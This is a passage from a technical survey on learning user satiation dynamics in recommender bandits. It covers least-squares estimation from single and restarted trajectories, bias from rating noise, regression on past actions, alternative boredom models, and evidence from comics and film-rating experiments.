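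When people return, the service can correct the paired estimator by subtracting one visit from another by the same person, which removes that person's d. In the example, the estimate of γ then converges to 0.5, the correct average, although no visitor has that value.

A third approach sorts visitors into groups. Rui and Dahleh (2025), in *Learning Clusters of Partially Observed Linear Dynamical Systems*, estimate a rough model from each trajectory, group similar trajectories, and then re-estimate one model per group from the pooled data. With N trajectories of length T in a group, the error shrinks as 1/√(NT).

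Rui and Dahleh compare systems by their impulse responses, the effects of a single input over time, because systems with similar parameters can behave very differently. For satiation, the impulse response of a pull is the list of penalties λγ, λγ², λγ³ and so on. Under constant repetition, satiation rises to 19 when the retention factor γ is 0.95 and to 99 when it is 0.99.

Their guarantee requires a known number of well-separated groups, with identical dynamics within each group. It also assumes normally distributed inputs, so it does not carry over directly to pulls, which are yes-or-no choices. How well grouping works for short visits depends on the noise. With three consecutive pulls and the two types above, even a classifier given the exact parameters of both types would misclassify about 4% of visits, or about 27% if the noise were three times as large.

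In practice, the service doesn't know the types or who belongs to which. *Eigenspace-Based Clustering for Personalized System Identification* (2026) describes a circular problem in which pooling data requires groups, but many methods for finding groups rely on estimates of the models. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) treats each trajectory's group as hidden and estimates the groups' sizes and dynamics together. Rui and Dahleh warn that earlier methods of this kind, which rely on sixth-order moments, may need a lot of data.

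The service can estimate the parameters separately for each person who returns often. Under the conditions of the table, 20 visits by one listener would give a typical error in γ of about 0.02 using all transitions, compared with 0.27 using the paired estimator. Separate estimates avoid the bias from pooling but have more variance, so which predicts better depends on how much people differ. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the difference in prediction error between pooled and individual estimates. Its method is designed for large panels with long individual histories, so it suits regular listeners better than occasional visitors.

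## Estimating the parameters from one long trajectory

The paired estimator subtracts a second visit from the first, so it cannot be used on one long session. The system can still estimate γ and λ from that session by ordinary least squares.

### Fitting a line to one record

Liu and colleagues have the system pull one arm n + 1 times in a row and then move on to the next arm. As in a short visit with consecutive pulls, the satiation influence x follows

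x(j+1) = γx(j) + d + w(j), where d = λγ and x(1) = 0.

The noise w has mean zero and variance v² = λ²σ². In this section n counts these transitions, not visits.

Least squares fits a line to the n pairs of successive x values by minimizing the total squared error:

γ̂ = Σ (x(j) − x̄)·x(j+1) / Σ (x(j) − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of x(1) to x(n). The estimate d̂ is the average of x(2) to x(n+1) minus γ̂x̄, and the estimate of λ is again |d̂/γ̂|. The same kind of fit did best in the previous section's table, where it used many visits.

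### Why dependence breaks the earlier proof

Substituting the model into the formula gives the error:

γ̂ − γ = Σ (x(j) − x̄)·w(j) / Σ (x(j) − x̄)².

With independent visits, the proof could bound the two sums separately. In a single record, the noise w(3) changes x(4), and through it x(5), x(6) and so on, so the same noise enters both sums. The textbook analysis of regression holds the x values fixed and treats the noise as random. Here, fixing the x values leaves almost nothing random, because the parameters and the x values up to x(n) determine every w except the last.

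The dependence also makes least squares underestimate γ on average. Once the arm has settled, the underestimate averages about (1 + 3γ)/n, by a standard approximation. For γ = 0.8 and n = 100 this is 0.034, compared with a typical random error of 0.06.

*Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) shows that linear systems are easier to estimate when the effects of past noise last longer. Noise lasts longer in an arm with γ = 0.8 than in one with γ = 0.5, which spreads the x values more widely and makes the slope easier to measure. In large samples the typical error in γ is √((1 − γ²)/n). With n = 100, that is 0.060 for γ = 0.8 and 0.087 for γ = 0.5. The traditional argument predicts the opposite because it relies on mixing, the tendency of a process's dependence on its past to fade. If observations τ steps apart are nearly independent, then n dependent observations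 are worth at least roughly n/τ independent ones. Dependence fades more slowly when γ = 0.8, so τ is larger and the argument predicts a worse estimate of γ.

### The small-ball condition

To bound the error without mixing, Simchowitz and colleagues need to know that the sum of squares on the bottom is rarely small. They use a condition called block martingale small-ball. A sequence Z(1), Z(2), … satisfies it with block length k, size ν and probability p if, for every step j,

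(1/k) × Σ P(|Z(j+i)| ≥ ν, given everything up to step j) ≥ p,

where the sum runs over i = 1 to k. In words, whatever has happened so far, Z has a reasonable chance of being at least ν away from zero during the next k steps. "Small ball" refers to the interval from −ν to ν, in which the sequence must not get stuck.

The condition allows strong dependence, because it requires only some fresh randomness in every block. For example, in a linear system driven only by noise, the value several steps ahead has a normal distribution given the current state. A normal variable is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability at least 3/10, whatever its mean. By the second half of a block, enough noise has built up to make the standard deviation usefully large, so the probability averaged over the whole block is at least 3/20.

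Now divide a record of T steps into blocks of length k. The sum of Z² can be small only if Z stays small in most of the blocks, and each block is a new chance to escape. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that

P(Σ Z² ≤ (ν²p²/8) × k⌊T/k⌋) ≤ exp(−p²⌊T/k⌋/8).

Longer blocks allow a larger ν, since more noise accumulates, but leave fewer blocks and so a weaker probability.

The numerator of the error formula needs a different argument. Each w(j) has mean zero given the past, so each term in the sum does too, though its size depends on earlier results. The proof bounds this sum relative to the observed sum of squares of the x values rather than a fixed worst case. If the x values spread widely, the numerator may grow, but the denominator grows with it. Bounding the two separately would give a looser result that gets worse for slowly mixing systems.

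For regressions with several variables, the condition must hold in every direction, meaning for every weighted sum of the variables. The theorem also requires an upper limit on the size of the variables that holds with high probability, but the bound depends on this limit only logarithmically. (Liu and colleagues reverse the inequality when they restate this requirement, though their proof checks the correct version.) The error then shrinks as 1/√T, and it is smaller when there is more variation in the direction that varies least.

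### What the theorem guarantees for satiation

The regression for satiation has two variables, x(j) and the constant 1 for the intercept. The direction that is hard to estimate is x minus its long-run average. This difference is large early on because the arm is not yet satiated, but once the arm settles, only noise keeps it from zero.

Liu and colleagues cannot apply the condition directly, because the size ν that they can guarantee depends on the current x, which may be unusually large by chance. They prove instead that ν stays above a fixed level throughout the record with high probability. Their Theorem 3 states that once n exceeds some minimum, the combined error in γ and d is at most a constant times 1/√(ψn), with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula for ψ is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let h = d/(1 − γ) be the long-run average of x, and let q = v²/(1 − γ²) be its long-run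 variance. Then

ψ = √min{ q/(16h² + q), q/4 }.

The ratio q/(16h² + q) compares the variation in x with its distance from zero. The intercept d is the predicted next x when the current x is zero, but most of the data lie near h. If h is large and x barely varies, the fitted line extends far beyond the data to reach zero, so a small error in its slope changes the intercept a lot. The other term, q/4, is smaller only when 16h² + q is below 4, as for an arm with very little satiation, and then the spread of x limits the accuracy.

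Liu and colleagues note that estimation gets slower as d increases. In the large-sample formulas, this slowdown is in the estimate of d, whose error is √((v² + h²(1 − γ²))/n) and grows with h. The error in γ is √((1 − γ²)/n), which does not depend on d.

The last step of the proof inserts ψ into the general theorem, but it seems this should be ψ², because the supporting lemma bounds the variation in the worst direction by a multiple of ψ². Since ψ is below 1, using ψ makes the bound too small, and the rate should be 1/(ψ√n). A check with low noise supports the correction. The proof's constant contains v, so the printed bound would shrink towards zero as the noise does, but the true large-sample error in γ is the same at every noise level. With ψ², the noise cancels.

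The slip does not affect the 1/√n rate, which also holds for the estimate of λ as long as γ̂ is positive. But the theorem does not help in choosing a session length, because with the constants in the proof, the bound applies only after more than 1.5 million pulls of an arm.

### The simulation

Liu and colleagues also tested the estimator on simulated data from the five arms used in their planning tests. They averaged the absolute errors over 30 runs and plotted them against n on log-log axes. The errors in γ and λ fall along lines with a slope of about −1/2, so they shrink roughly as 1/√n. The simulated rewards come from the model that the estimator fits, so the test supports the estimator's theory but cannot show whether real listeners satiate this way.

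Although both errors shrink at the same rate, λ can take several times as much data to estimate as γ. In a settled record, the typical relative error in λ is about c/√n, where c = √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))/γ is between 3.3 and 3.8 for all five arms. Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes roughly 1,100 to 1,400 transitions, whereas reducing the typical error in γ to 0.05 takes 300 or fewer. Playing a three-minute song 1,200 times would take 60 hours.

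### Why a settled arm teaches so little

Repeated pulls give informative data only at first. The average reward completes 95% of its fall after five repeats when γ = 0.5, and after 14 when γ = 0.8. From then on, the reward fluctuates around its floor, and the estimator has to learn γ from how quickly random disturbances die away.

The floor is easy to measure, and it determines h = λγ/(1 − γ). The data then constrain γ and d mainly through the relation d = h(1 − γ), so if the estimate of γ is too low, the estimate of d is almost certainly too high. For γ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.1, the noise variance Liu and colleagues report for their simulation, the correlation between the two errors is −0.99.

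The arm with γ = 0.8, λ = 2 and b = 10 has h = 8, so its average reward settles at 2 under constant repetition. The values γ = 0.7 and λ = 3.43 produce the same floor, so they also give the same average reward for another immediate repeat. They give a different reward after a rest. If the next pull comes five steps after the last one, the true average reward is 6.72, but the wrong values predict 8.08. A planner needs these predictions to decide how long to rest each arm, and data collected after the reward has settled determine them poorly.

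Without noise, every x after the initial fall would equal 8, and no number of further repeats could separate γ from λ. Tu and colleagues show when a single trajectory fails with a similar example, in which they draw the variables once at random and copy them at every later step. If there are fewer trajectories than variables, some combination of variables never changes, and the error does not shrink however long the trajectories are. To avoid this, one can either assume that the process keeps moving by itself or restart it.

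### One long run against many fresh starts

We can calculate how much restarting helps from the information each transition gives about the slope. In a regression with an unknown intercept, this is the variance of x divided by the variance of the noise. Dividing x by λ gives the satiation level s, whose noise has variance σ², so λ cancels from the ratio. The typical error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

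Once a long run has settled, the variance of s is σ²/(1 − γ²). Dividing this by the noise variance σ² gives the information per transition, 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 2.8 for γ = 0.8 at any noise level.

Suppose that every run restarts after ten transitions. The average satiation before each transition is 4(1 − 0.8^i) for i = 0 to 9, which climbs from 0 to 3.46. Over these ten values, 0.8^i averages 0.446 and its square averages 0.2746, so the variance of the average satiation is 16 × (0.2746 − 0.446²), or about 1.21. Dividing by σ² = 0.1 gives about 12 from the average path. Noise adds another 2.0, slightly less than in a settled run because it builds up from zero after each restart, so the total is about 14.

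Lower noise increases this advantage. If σ² were 0.01, as in the previous section's table, the average path would supply about 120 per transition, while a settled run would still supply 2.8.

A fair comparison must also count the first pull of each visit, which gives b but adds no transition. The table compares different ways of dividing 1,320 pulls of the same arm, with γ = 0.8, λ = 2 and σ² = 0.1. It uses large-sample formulas for ordinary least squares on all transitions.

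| Arrangement of 1,320 pulls | Typical error in γ | Typical error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | 0.016 | 10% |
| 440 fresh visits of 3 pulls | 0.023 | 4% |
| 220 fresh visits of 6 pulls | 0.010 | 3% |
| 120 fresh visits of 11 pulls | 0.008 | 3% |

Compared with the long run, visits of 11 pulls halve the error in γ and cut the error in λ to a third. With only three pulls, a visit ends before satiation has moved far, so the long run gives a better estimate of γ. The long run still gives a worse estimate of λ, because its data lie far from x = 0.

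The unbroken run includes one initial fall, which provides about as much information as 160 settled transitions. In a short session, this fall provides most of the information, and further repeats of the song add little.

### Whether independence is what helps

Short visits help because they show the arm at many different levels of satiation, not because they are independent. If the system could draw independent transitions from the settled state, each with its own x and the x that follows, every pair would still carry 2.8 units of information about γ. Dependence therefore doesn't reduce the information here in large samples.

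General results also show that dependence alone need not slow learning. *Learning with little mixing* (2022) analyzes least squares on dependent data and finds that, in many situations, the prediction error eventually shrinks as if the samples were independent, after a finite "burn-in" period. Tu and colleagues describe a related result for a single trajectory, in which the required burn-in grows with the mixing time. A slowly fading process may therefore need a longer record to reach the same rate as independent samples.

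In *Policy evaluation from a single path*, Duan and Wainwright (2022) study a related problem, estimating the long-run discounted reward of a fixed policy. In simulations with 5,000 trials per setting, they compare one continuous path with independent transitions from the same long-run distribution. When the class of functions they fit contains the true answer, the two kinds of data give nearly the same error once the sample is large enough, whether mixing is fast or slow. Otherwise, the single path gives a larger error, especially when mixing is slow. Fitting rewards over several steps at a time, instead of one, reduces this extra error.

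This comparison isolates the effect of dependence between transitions. It does not measure the benefit of starting independent episodes from a fresh state, because the independent transitions all come from the long-run distribution. For satiation, it suggests that a long session is a reasonable source of data if the linear model is right, but a riskier one if the model is wrong and satiation fades slowly.

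Tu and colleagues compare long and short trajectories more directly. For m trajectories of length T in a system with D variables, they prove that the worst-case squared prediction error is proportional to D/(mT) once m is large enough relative to D. With fewer trajectories, it can be as large as D²/(m²T), up to logarithmic factors. This worse rate comes from a system in which past disturbances never fade, whereas satiation always fades. With only two variables, the possible increase in error is small in any case.

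Their bound on parameter error is more useful for satiation. It divides by mT times the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the variables move, on average over a trajectory, in the direction where they move least. For the arm in the table, it is about 0.017 in a settled run and 0.22 in fresh visits of 11 pulls. The bound depends on the total number of observations in the same way in both settings, so restarting improves the constant but not the rate.

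The service may also not need more data per listener if it already knows a few possible listener types. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (2024) uses the small-ball condition to study how to choose among a finite number of candidate systems. If the true system is among the candidates and the trajectory is long enough, the candidate that makes the data most likely is the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. One of the length requirements grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a modest increase in length makes a mistake much less likely, but that requirement still comes to several hundred blocks at 95% confidence.

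### Resting an arm is a partial restart

The system cannot reset a listener's satiation, but it can lower it by playing something else. At the floor, the arm with γ = 0.8 has an average satiation of 4. If the next pull comes eight steps after the last one, the average drops to 0.84, and after 15 steps it drops to 0.18. Further pulls then repeat most of the initial fall in reward. The restart is only partial because some satiation remains and because noise keeps accumulating between pulls.

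A system with five arms to explore can include these rests without taking more steps than it would with one long block per arm. It can cycle through the arms in bursts of 11 pulls, so that each arm rests for 44 steps between bursts. By then almost none of the earlier satiation is left. For the arm in the table, 120 such bursts would give a typical error of about 0.0075 in γ and 3% in λ, about the same as 120 fresh visits.

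The regression must leave out the transition that spans each rest, since only consecutive pulls follow the original line. The general theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues allows this because it requires each response to be linear in its covariates plus fresh noise, but does not require the covariates to be the previous response.

The estimator fails if the system treats transitions with different gaps between pulls alike, because the slope and intercept depend on the gap. Suppose the gaps for the γ = 0.8 arm alternate between one step and three. The true slopes are 0.8 and 0.512, but direct calculation gives a long-run slope of 0.36 for a single line fitted to all the transitions. The arm is less satiated after each long gap, and a short gap always follows, so low satiation tends to lead to high satiation, which pulls the slope down. Reading this slope as γ also makes the estimate of λ about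 3.2 times too large.

This matters once the system starts to follow a plan, because good plans rarely space their pulls evenly. Liu and colleagues call the need to estimate the dynamics the main obstacle to combining exploration with earning reward, and they suggest maximum likelihood as a practical alternative. It chooses the parameter values under which the whole record is most probable, so it can use every gap and gives the longer, noisier ones less weight. If the noise level is also unknown, the best λ for each trial γ is a weighted average, so one only has to search over γ. The method is harder to analyze theoretically because the estimate is no longer a simple ratio of sums and the data are still dependent. Liu and colleagues leave open how many pulls maximum likelihood would need.

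## Noisy rewards and wrong models of satiation

The estimation errors described so far shrink as the record grows if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewards have no noise of their own, so the first pull gives b exactly and each later pull gives the satiation influence exactly. The second is that satiation follows the linear model. If either assumption fails, more data can bring the estimates closer to the wrong values.

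### Ratings with noise of their own

A listener may rate a song 7 one day and 8 the next for reasons unrelated to satiation. Suppose each reward is b − λs(t) + e(t), where e is independent noise with mean zero and variance η². The estimator of Liu and colleagues takes the first reward, now b + e(1), as the base reward and subtracts every later reward from it. Instead of the true satiation influence x(j), it uses

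x̃(j) = x(j) + e(1) − e(j).

In one long run of pulls, e(1) shifts all these values by the same amount, so it doesn't change the slope of the fitted line. The other term, e(j), does. It spreads the x̃ values out without making them any better at predicting the next one, which flattens the line. Once the arm has settled, x has variance V = λ²σ²/(1 − γ²), and the estimate tends to

γ̂ → γ × V/(V + η²).

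Statisticians call this effect attenuation. If λ = 1, γ = 0.8, and the noise variances σ² and η² are both 0.1, then V is 0.278, the fraction is 0.735, and the estimate of γ tends to 0.59.

The error in γ also causes an error in the estimate of λ. The long-run average of x is λγ/(1 − γ) = 4, and the fitted line must pass through it, so the intercept tends to 4 × (1 − 0.59), or 1.65. Dividing by the estimate of γ gives λ̂ = 2.8, almost three times the true value. λ̂ also shifts by 0.7 × e(1), typically about 0.22 in either direction. A longer run cannot average out e(1), because the arm has only one first pull.

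The fitted model still correctly predicts the reward of endless repetition, because the noise does not bias the long-run average, but its forecast of recovery is badly wrong. The table gives the average reward lost to satiation when a settled arm is next pulled after a rest, assuming e(1) = 0.

| Steps since the last pull | True loss | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 2.35 |
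| 3 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The fitted model predicts that the reward returns to within 0.5 of its base after five steps, but it actually takes eleven. The model overestimates the reward lost by immediately repeating a fresh arm, predicting 1.65 instead of 0.8.

A planner using these estimates returns to the arm too early. Suppose the only alternative always gives a reward 0.5 below this arm's base reward. The best regular schedule is to pull the satiating arm every nine steps, which yields 0.038 more reward per step than never pulling it. Under the fitted model, the best schedule is every six steps, with a predicted gain of 0.063 per step, but the true gain from that schedule is 0.024.

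The bias is worst when satiation has no noise. Then V is zero in a settled run, so the estimate of γ tends to zero and the estimate of λ grows without limit. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that their planning results also cover noisy rewards with noise-free satiation, but their estimator fails in this case.

### Fresh starts reduce the bias

Short visits suffer less from attenuation because the initial fall in reward spreads out the true x values. They have another problem, however. Each visit's first rating enters all of that visit's x̃ values, so an unusually high first rating makes every later drop in the visit look larger. With the same parameters as above, direct calculation gives these limits:

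| Data | Estimate of γ tends to | Estimate of λ tends to |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One long run | 0.59 | about 2.8 |
| Paired visits of 3 pulls | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Visits of 11 pulls, each using its own first rating | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Visits of 11 pulls, all using the average first rating | 0.75 | 1.23 |

The last two rows use ordinary least squares on all transitions. Using each visit's own first rating gives the better estimates there only by luck, because its upward bias partly cancels the attenuation. For the paired estimator with three pulls, the limit is (γv² + η²)/(v² + 2η²), where v² = λ²σ². If rating noise dominates, this approaches one half whatever the true γ is. A service could then conclude that half of its listeners' satiation remains after each step, when its data are almost entirely noise.

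A long, settled run allows a simple correction. Rating noise is independent from step to step, so it adds nothing to the covariance between rewards at different times. Dividing the covariance between rewards two steps apart by the covariance between rewards one step apart therefore gives γ, which in the example is 0.178/0.222 = 0.8. But the method relies on random movements in satiation. If these are small, both covariances are close to zero and the ratio is unreliable.

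### Predicting rewards from past pulls

A more general remedy is to stop using past rewards as predictors. Choi and colleagues instead regress each reward on the actions that came before it. The system records those actions exactly, even if it measures enjoyment poorly, so rating noise affects only the quantity being predicted.

Their model is broader than the rebounding bandit. The action u(t) is a list of p numbers, and s(t) is a list of hidden levels. They follow

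reward(t) = u(t)ᵀC s(t) + e(t),
s(t+1) = A s(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The matrix A describes how the hidden levels fade and affect one another, B describes how actions change them, and C describes how they affect the reward of each action. The superscript ᵀ turns the list into a row, so the product is a single number. The noise terms e and w have mean zero. The matrix A must be stable, meaning the effect of any action eventually fades.

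Substituting the second equation into the first repeatedly removes the hidden levels:

reward(t) = u(t)ᵀ[CB u(t−1) + CAB u(t−2) + CA²B u(t−3) + …] + noise.

The matrices CB, CAB, CA²B and so on are called Markov parameters, and each links the action taken a certain number of steps ago to the present reward. For the rebounding bandit, A and B both have the arms' γ values on the diagonal, and C has their −λ values. The Markov parameters therefore contain −λγ, −λγ², −λγ³ and so on, which are the penalties for pairs of pulls one, two and three steps apart. These penalties and the base rewards are all we need to evaluate a fixed plan. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that different choices of A, B and C can produce the same rewards in the general model.

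The list of past actions keeps growing, so Choi and colleagues keep only the last L. The effect of the omitted actions shrinks geometrically with L. The regression has p²L unknowns, one for each combination of an entry in the current action, an entry in a past action and a time gap. During H steps of exploration, the system sets each entry of the action to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. This avoids the problem with a settled arm, whose history hardly varies. The random actions make the predictors uncorrelated, and with enough steps the data vary substantially in every direction.

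#### The error bound

Once H − L is at least a constant times (L + 1)(p²L log(p²L) + log((L + 1)/δ)), the total error in the first L Markov parameters is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first comes from leaving out older actions:

φρᴸ‖C‖/(1 − ρ) × √(p³Lβ log(1/δ)/(H − L)).

Here ρ is a rate of decay below 1, φ is a constant such that the size of Aᵏ never exceeds φρᵏ, ‖C‖ is the size of C, and β measures how strongly actions and noise disturb the hidden levels in one step. The second term comes from noise:

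(η + √p Λ) × √((p²L log(p²L(H − L)) + log(L/δ))/(H − L)).

Λ adds up the effects of noise in the hidden levels over L steps. Both terms shrink roughly as 1/√H, even though all the data come from one trajectory. Rating noise makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. The bound depends on the failure probability δ only through a logarithm, whereas an earlier bound by some of the same researchers grew as 1/√δ. This improvement requires a stronger assumption, since the earlier result allowed noise with much more frequent extreme values.

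The appendix restates the first term with p in place of p³L, but the proof supports p³L. One step of the proof also appears to be invalid, because it replaces a sum of vectors with a sum of numbers that can cancel when the vectors do not. This should not affect the overall rate, since even a crude bound on the omitted actions shrinks like ρᴸ, which is negligible if L is a large enough multiple of log H.

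#### Applying it to pulls

The published method does not fit the rebounding bandit directly, because the method has no base rewards and its actions are lists of +1s and −1s, whereas a recommender picks one item at a time. A natural adaptation is to choose arms at random and run a separate regression for each arm. The outcomes are the rewards from that arm's pulls, and the predictors are L yes-or-no variables that record whether the system also pulled the arm one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. The intercept estimates b, and the coefficients estimate the penalties.

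Suppose one of two arms has the parameters used above. After 1,000 random steps, the typical error in each of its penalties is about 0.055 by direct calculation, while the true penalties start at 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. Truncation causes a bias that the ±1 design avoids. Pulls older than L steps lower the average reward, and the regression includes this drop in b, so the estimate of b is too low by 0.21 with L = 10 and by 0.02 with L = 20.

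The regression is less efficient when ratings are free of noise, because it treats random changes in satiation as unexplained, while a method that uses past rewards can observe them. When the noise level is unknown, choosing between the two therefore means weighing the possible gain in precision from using past rewards against the risk of bias.

#### Planning and regret

After exploration, Choi and colleagues' system commits to a fixed plan for the remaining steps. The forecast total is a sum over pairs of actions, much like the objective for the rebounding bandit. Choi and colleagues first let each number in an action take any value from −1 to +1. The total is linear in each number when the others are fixed, so the number can always be moved to at least one end of the range without lowering the total. Some best plan therefore uses only +1 and −1.

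Finding that plan is NP-hard because the problem includes MaxCut, the task of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The approximate method described earlier rounds its vectors by drawing a random plane through the origin and assigning +1 to vectors on one side and −1 to those on the other. For MaxCut, this method guarantees about 88% of the optimum on average. Choi and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for their problem, and its strength depends on the particular matrix.

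Regret is measured against the best fixed plan. Exploration adds regret at most proportional to H. Planning with the wrong parameters adds regret at most proportional to the product of T and the estimation error, and this product is roughly T/√H. Setting H to about T^(2/3) balances the two and gives regret of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. Work from 2026 improves on this rate. The proof assumes that the system finds the best plan under its estimates, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to the rounded plans.

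#### What the experiments test

All the experiments use synthetic data. For the regret test, Choi and colleagues simulate three hidden levels that retain 30%, 15% and 12% of their value per step, with two numbers in each action. They tune the constants for H and L at T = 1,500 and average the results over 20 runs. Regret closely follows the T^(2/3) curve when the system plans with vectors and rounding, but grows almost in proportion to T when it uses the simpler method of flipping individual choices.

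This is a mild test of the remedy because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and the effects of actions fade much faster than in Liu and colleagues' five arms, where 50% to 80% of the effect remains after each step. The best plan is also unknown at these horizons, so the benchmark is the rounded plan computed with the true parameters.

A separate experiment measures estimation error with five hidden levels and three numbers in each action. When effects fade quickly, a short history gives smaller errors because there are fewer parameters to estimate. When about 90% of an effect survives each step, a longer history gives smaller errors. In both cases, the error temporarily rises when the number of observations is close to the number of unknowns.

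### When pulls do not simply add up

Regression on past pulls fits a separate coefficient for each time gap, so satiation need not decay geometrically. But it assumes that the effects of separate pulls add up. Several other models of satiation don't make this assumption, and a planner's mistakes depend on which model is true.

The simplest alternative makes an arm's reward depend only on the time since its last pull. Under this model, a second consecutive pull and a tenth give the same reward. Suppose the linear model is true, with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the other arm always gives a reward of 1.4. A service that measures second pulls at different spacings in fresh visits finds average rewards of 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63 after one, two and three steps. Assuming these values always apply, it pulls the first arm every second step and expects an average reward of 1.83. Because satiation builds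 up across pulls, the actual average is 1.70, while pulling every third step would give 1.79. Measuring long-run rewards at each spacing removes this mistake, but those values understate the reward from a fresh arm.

*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* extends this model to capture progressive satiation. Its state is the number of consecutive plays during a run and, after the run ends, the number of steps since the last play. The reward can fall throughout a run, but after a switch to another arm, the state no longer includes the run's length. In the linear model with λ = 1 and γ = 0.8, the expected loss after a one-step break is 3.2 if the break follows a long run and 0.64 if it follows a single play of a fresh arm. The last-switch model puts both cases in the same state, so a planner that uses it may schedule long runs with breaks that are far too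 short.

If one different song does refresh the listener, a planner that assumes slow linear decay makes the opposite mistake and leaves favorites unplayed for too long. The last-switch model also allows rewards to rise and fall with the length of a rest, for example when a listener enjoys something most at regular intervals. In the linear model, once satiation is positive, the expected reward only rises during a rest, so a planner using it cannot account for such a rhythm.

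This flexibility makes learning harder. When the system repeats a block of choices, the reward from each arm's first play depends on what came before the block, so the proposed algorithm excludes those plays from its estimates. Its regret against the optimal policy grows roughly as KT^(3/4), where K is the number of arms.

#### A fixed window of past choices

*Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, 2018) gives each item a "recency" score based on the last w choices. An appearance τ steps ago adds 1/τ to the item's score. The expected reward is a polynomial in this score. If the polynomial is a straight line, the effects of past pulls add up as in the linear model, but the penalties fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and stop after w steps. Higher powers allow the reward to rise before it falls.

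The state is a list of the last w choices, so noisy ratings cannot distort it. The main risk is the cutoff at w steps. If satiation follows the linear model with γ = 0.8, choices more than five steps old account for 33% of the satiation under constant repetition. A planner with w = 5 ignores that 33%, so in its model, resting an item for more than five steps has no added benefit. With w = 10, the planner ignores 11% of the satiation.

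#### Similar items

A different mistake is to treat similar arms as independent, which makes the planner overestimate the reward from alternating them. Suppose two songs each have b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and are so alike that playing either one satiates the listener equally with both. The planner expects an average reward of 2 from alternating them, but the listener experiences constant repetition and the reward falls to 0. If each song adds only half as much satiation to the other as to itself, the average is 1.

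Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, attribute user fatigue to irrelevant content and to boredom from too many similar recommendations. Choi and colleagues' model, like McAlister's inventories, can include such spillovers between items through off-diagonal entries in A, B and C. Their regression then estimates how every item affects every other, which for 50 songs means 2,500 coefficients per time gap. Grouping songs by attributes such as genre or tempo reduces the number, but the service must know which similarities matter to listeners.

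#### Thresholds

Satiation may also end abruptly. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume that a person always rejects an activity until enough sessions have passed, and after that accepts it with a fixed probability. The threshold and the probability differ between people and activities. Their algorithm first searches for the threshold, then learns the probability from suggestions above it.

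A planner that assumes gradual recovery may suggest an activity one session early because it expects only a small loss. If recovery actually has a threshold, the person will certainly reject the suggestion, which ends the session in this system. Assuming a threshold when recovery is gradual is a milder mistake. The planner treats every rest beyond the threshold as equally good, so it misses the extra enjoyment that a longer rest would bring.

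### Evidence from comics readers

The comics experiment described at the start is one of the few that measure how the order of recommendations changes enjoyment. Liu and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from the 316 of 360 who passed attention checks. Everyone finished the comics in less than half an hour, spending at least ten seconds on each. In the main comparison, 40 participants cycled through the genres and 38 read them in blocks. Other participants chose genres themselves or followed a standard bandit algorithm.

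Cycling raised the average rating in every genre, by between 0.05 and 0.57 points on the nine-point scale. The paper reports three of the five differences as statistically significant, at a level that allows a 10% chance of at least one false positive among the five.

The reported uncertainty looks too small. The confidence intervals come from resampling individual ratings, which ignores that some people rate everything higher than others do. The significance tests should avoid this problem because they reassign whole participants, yet their p-values closely match the narrow intervals. Judging by the range of participants' total scores, their average ratings have a standard deviation of about one point. A rough calculation on that basis gives:

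| Readers | Average advantage of cycling | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Less than daily | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Daily | −0.59 | 0.38 |

The evidence that less frequent readers prefer variety is still convincing, but the daily readers' preference for blocks could be due to chance. Agreement across all five genres adds little support, because a group that happens to include generous raters will score higher in every genre.

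For less frequent readers, the gap between the two orders widened as they read more comics from a genre, except with family comics. A model based only on time since the last pull does not predict this, because the spacing within each order stayed the same. The trend fits progressive satiation, though Liu and colleagues present it only as a description of the data. Tiredness from reading 50 comics and differences between comics in the same series may also have influenced the ratings.

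The experiment also cannot determine γ and λ. In the linear model, the average advantage of 0.94 fits γ = 0.8 with λ = 0.52 and γ = 0.5 with λ = 1.22 equally well, but these pairs imply very different recovery times. Distinguishing them would require several rest lengths, which random sequences would provide.

Ignoring satiation did not noticeably reduce enjoyment in this setting. One algorithm sampled the genres over about six comics and then showed only the genre with the highest average rating. Its users gave an average total of 324.5 points out of 450, compared with 316.5 for cycling and 301.6 for blocks. The difference between 324.5 and 316.5 could easily be due to chance. For many readers, a favorite genre may have mattered as much as variety over half an hour.

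### Evidence from films, advertisements and a home robot

Warlop and colleagues tested their recency model on MovieLens-100k, a public collection of film ratings. They sorted each user's ratings by time and calculated the average rating at each recency score, using a window of ten films. The average fell as recency rose for comedy, action and thriller films, but for drama it rose and then fell. A straight line explained 77% of the variation for comedies and none for dramas, while a quadratic explained 85% for comedies and 77% for dramas. A model in which repetition can only lower reward would miss the initial rise for drama.

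These curves may not reflect boredom alone. The timestamps show when users submitted ratings, not when they watched the films. Someone who rates a list of old favorites in one evening can produce falling ratings without getting bored. Users also chose the films themselves, so users with high recency scores for a genre may differ from other users. The random assignment in the comics experiment rules out this kind of selection.

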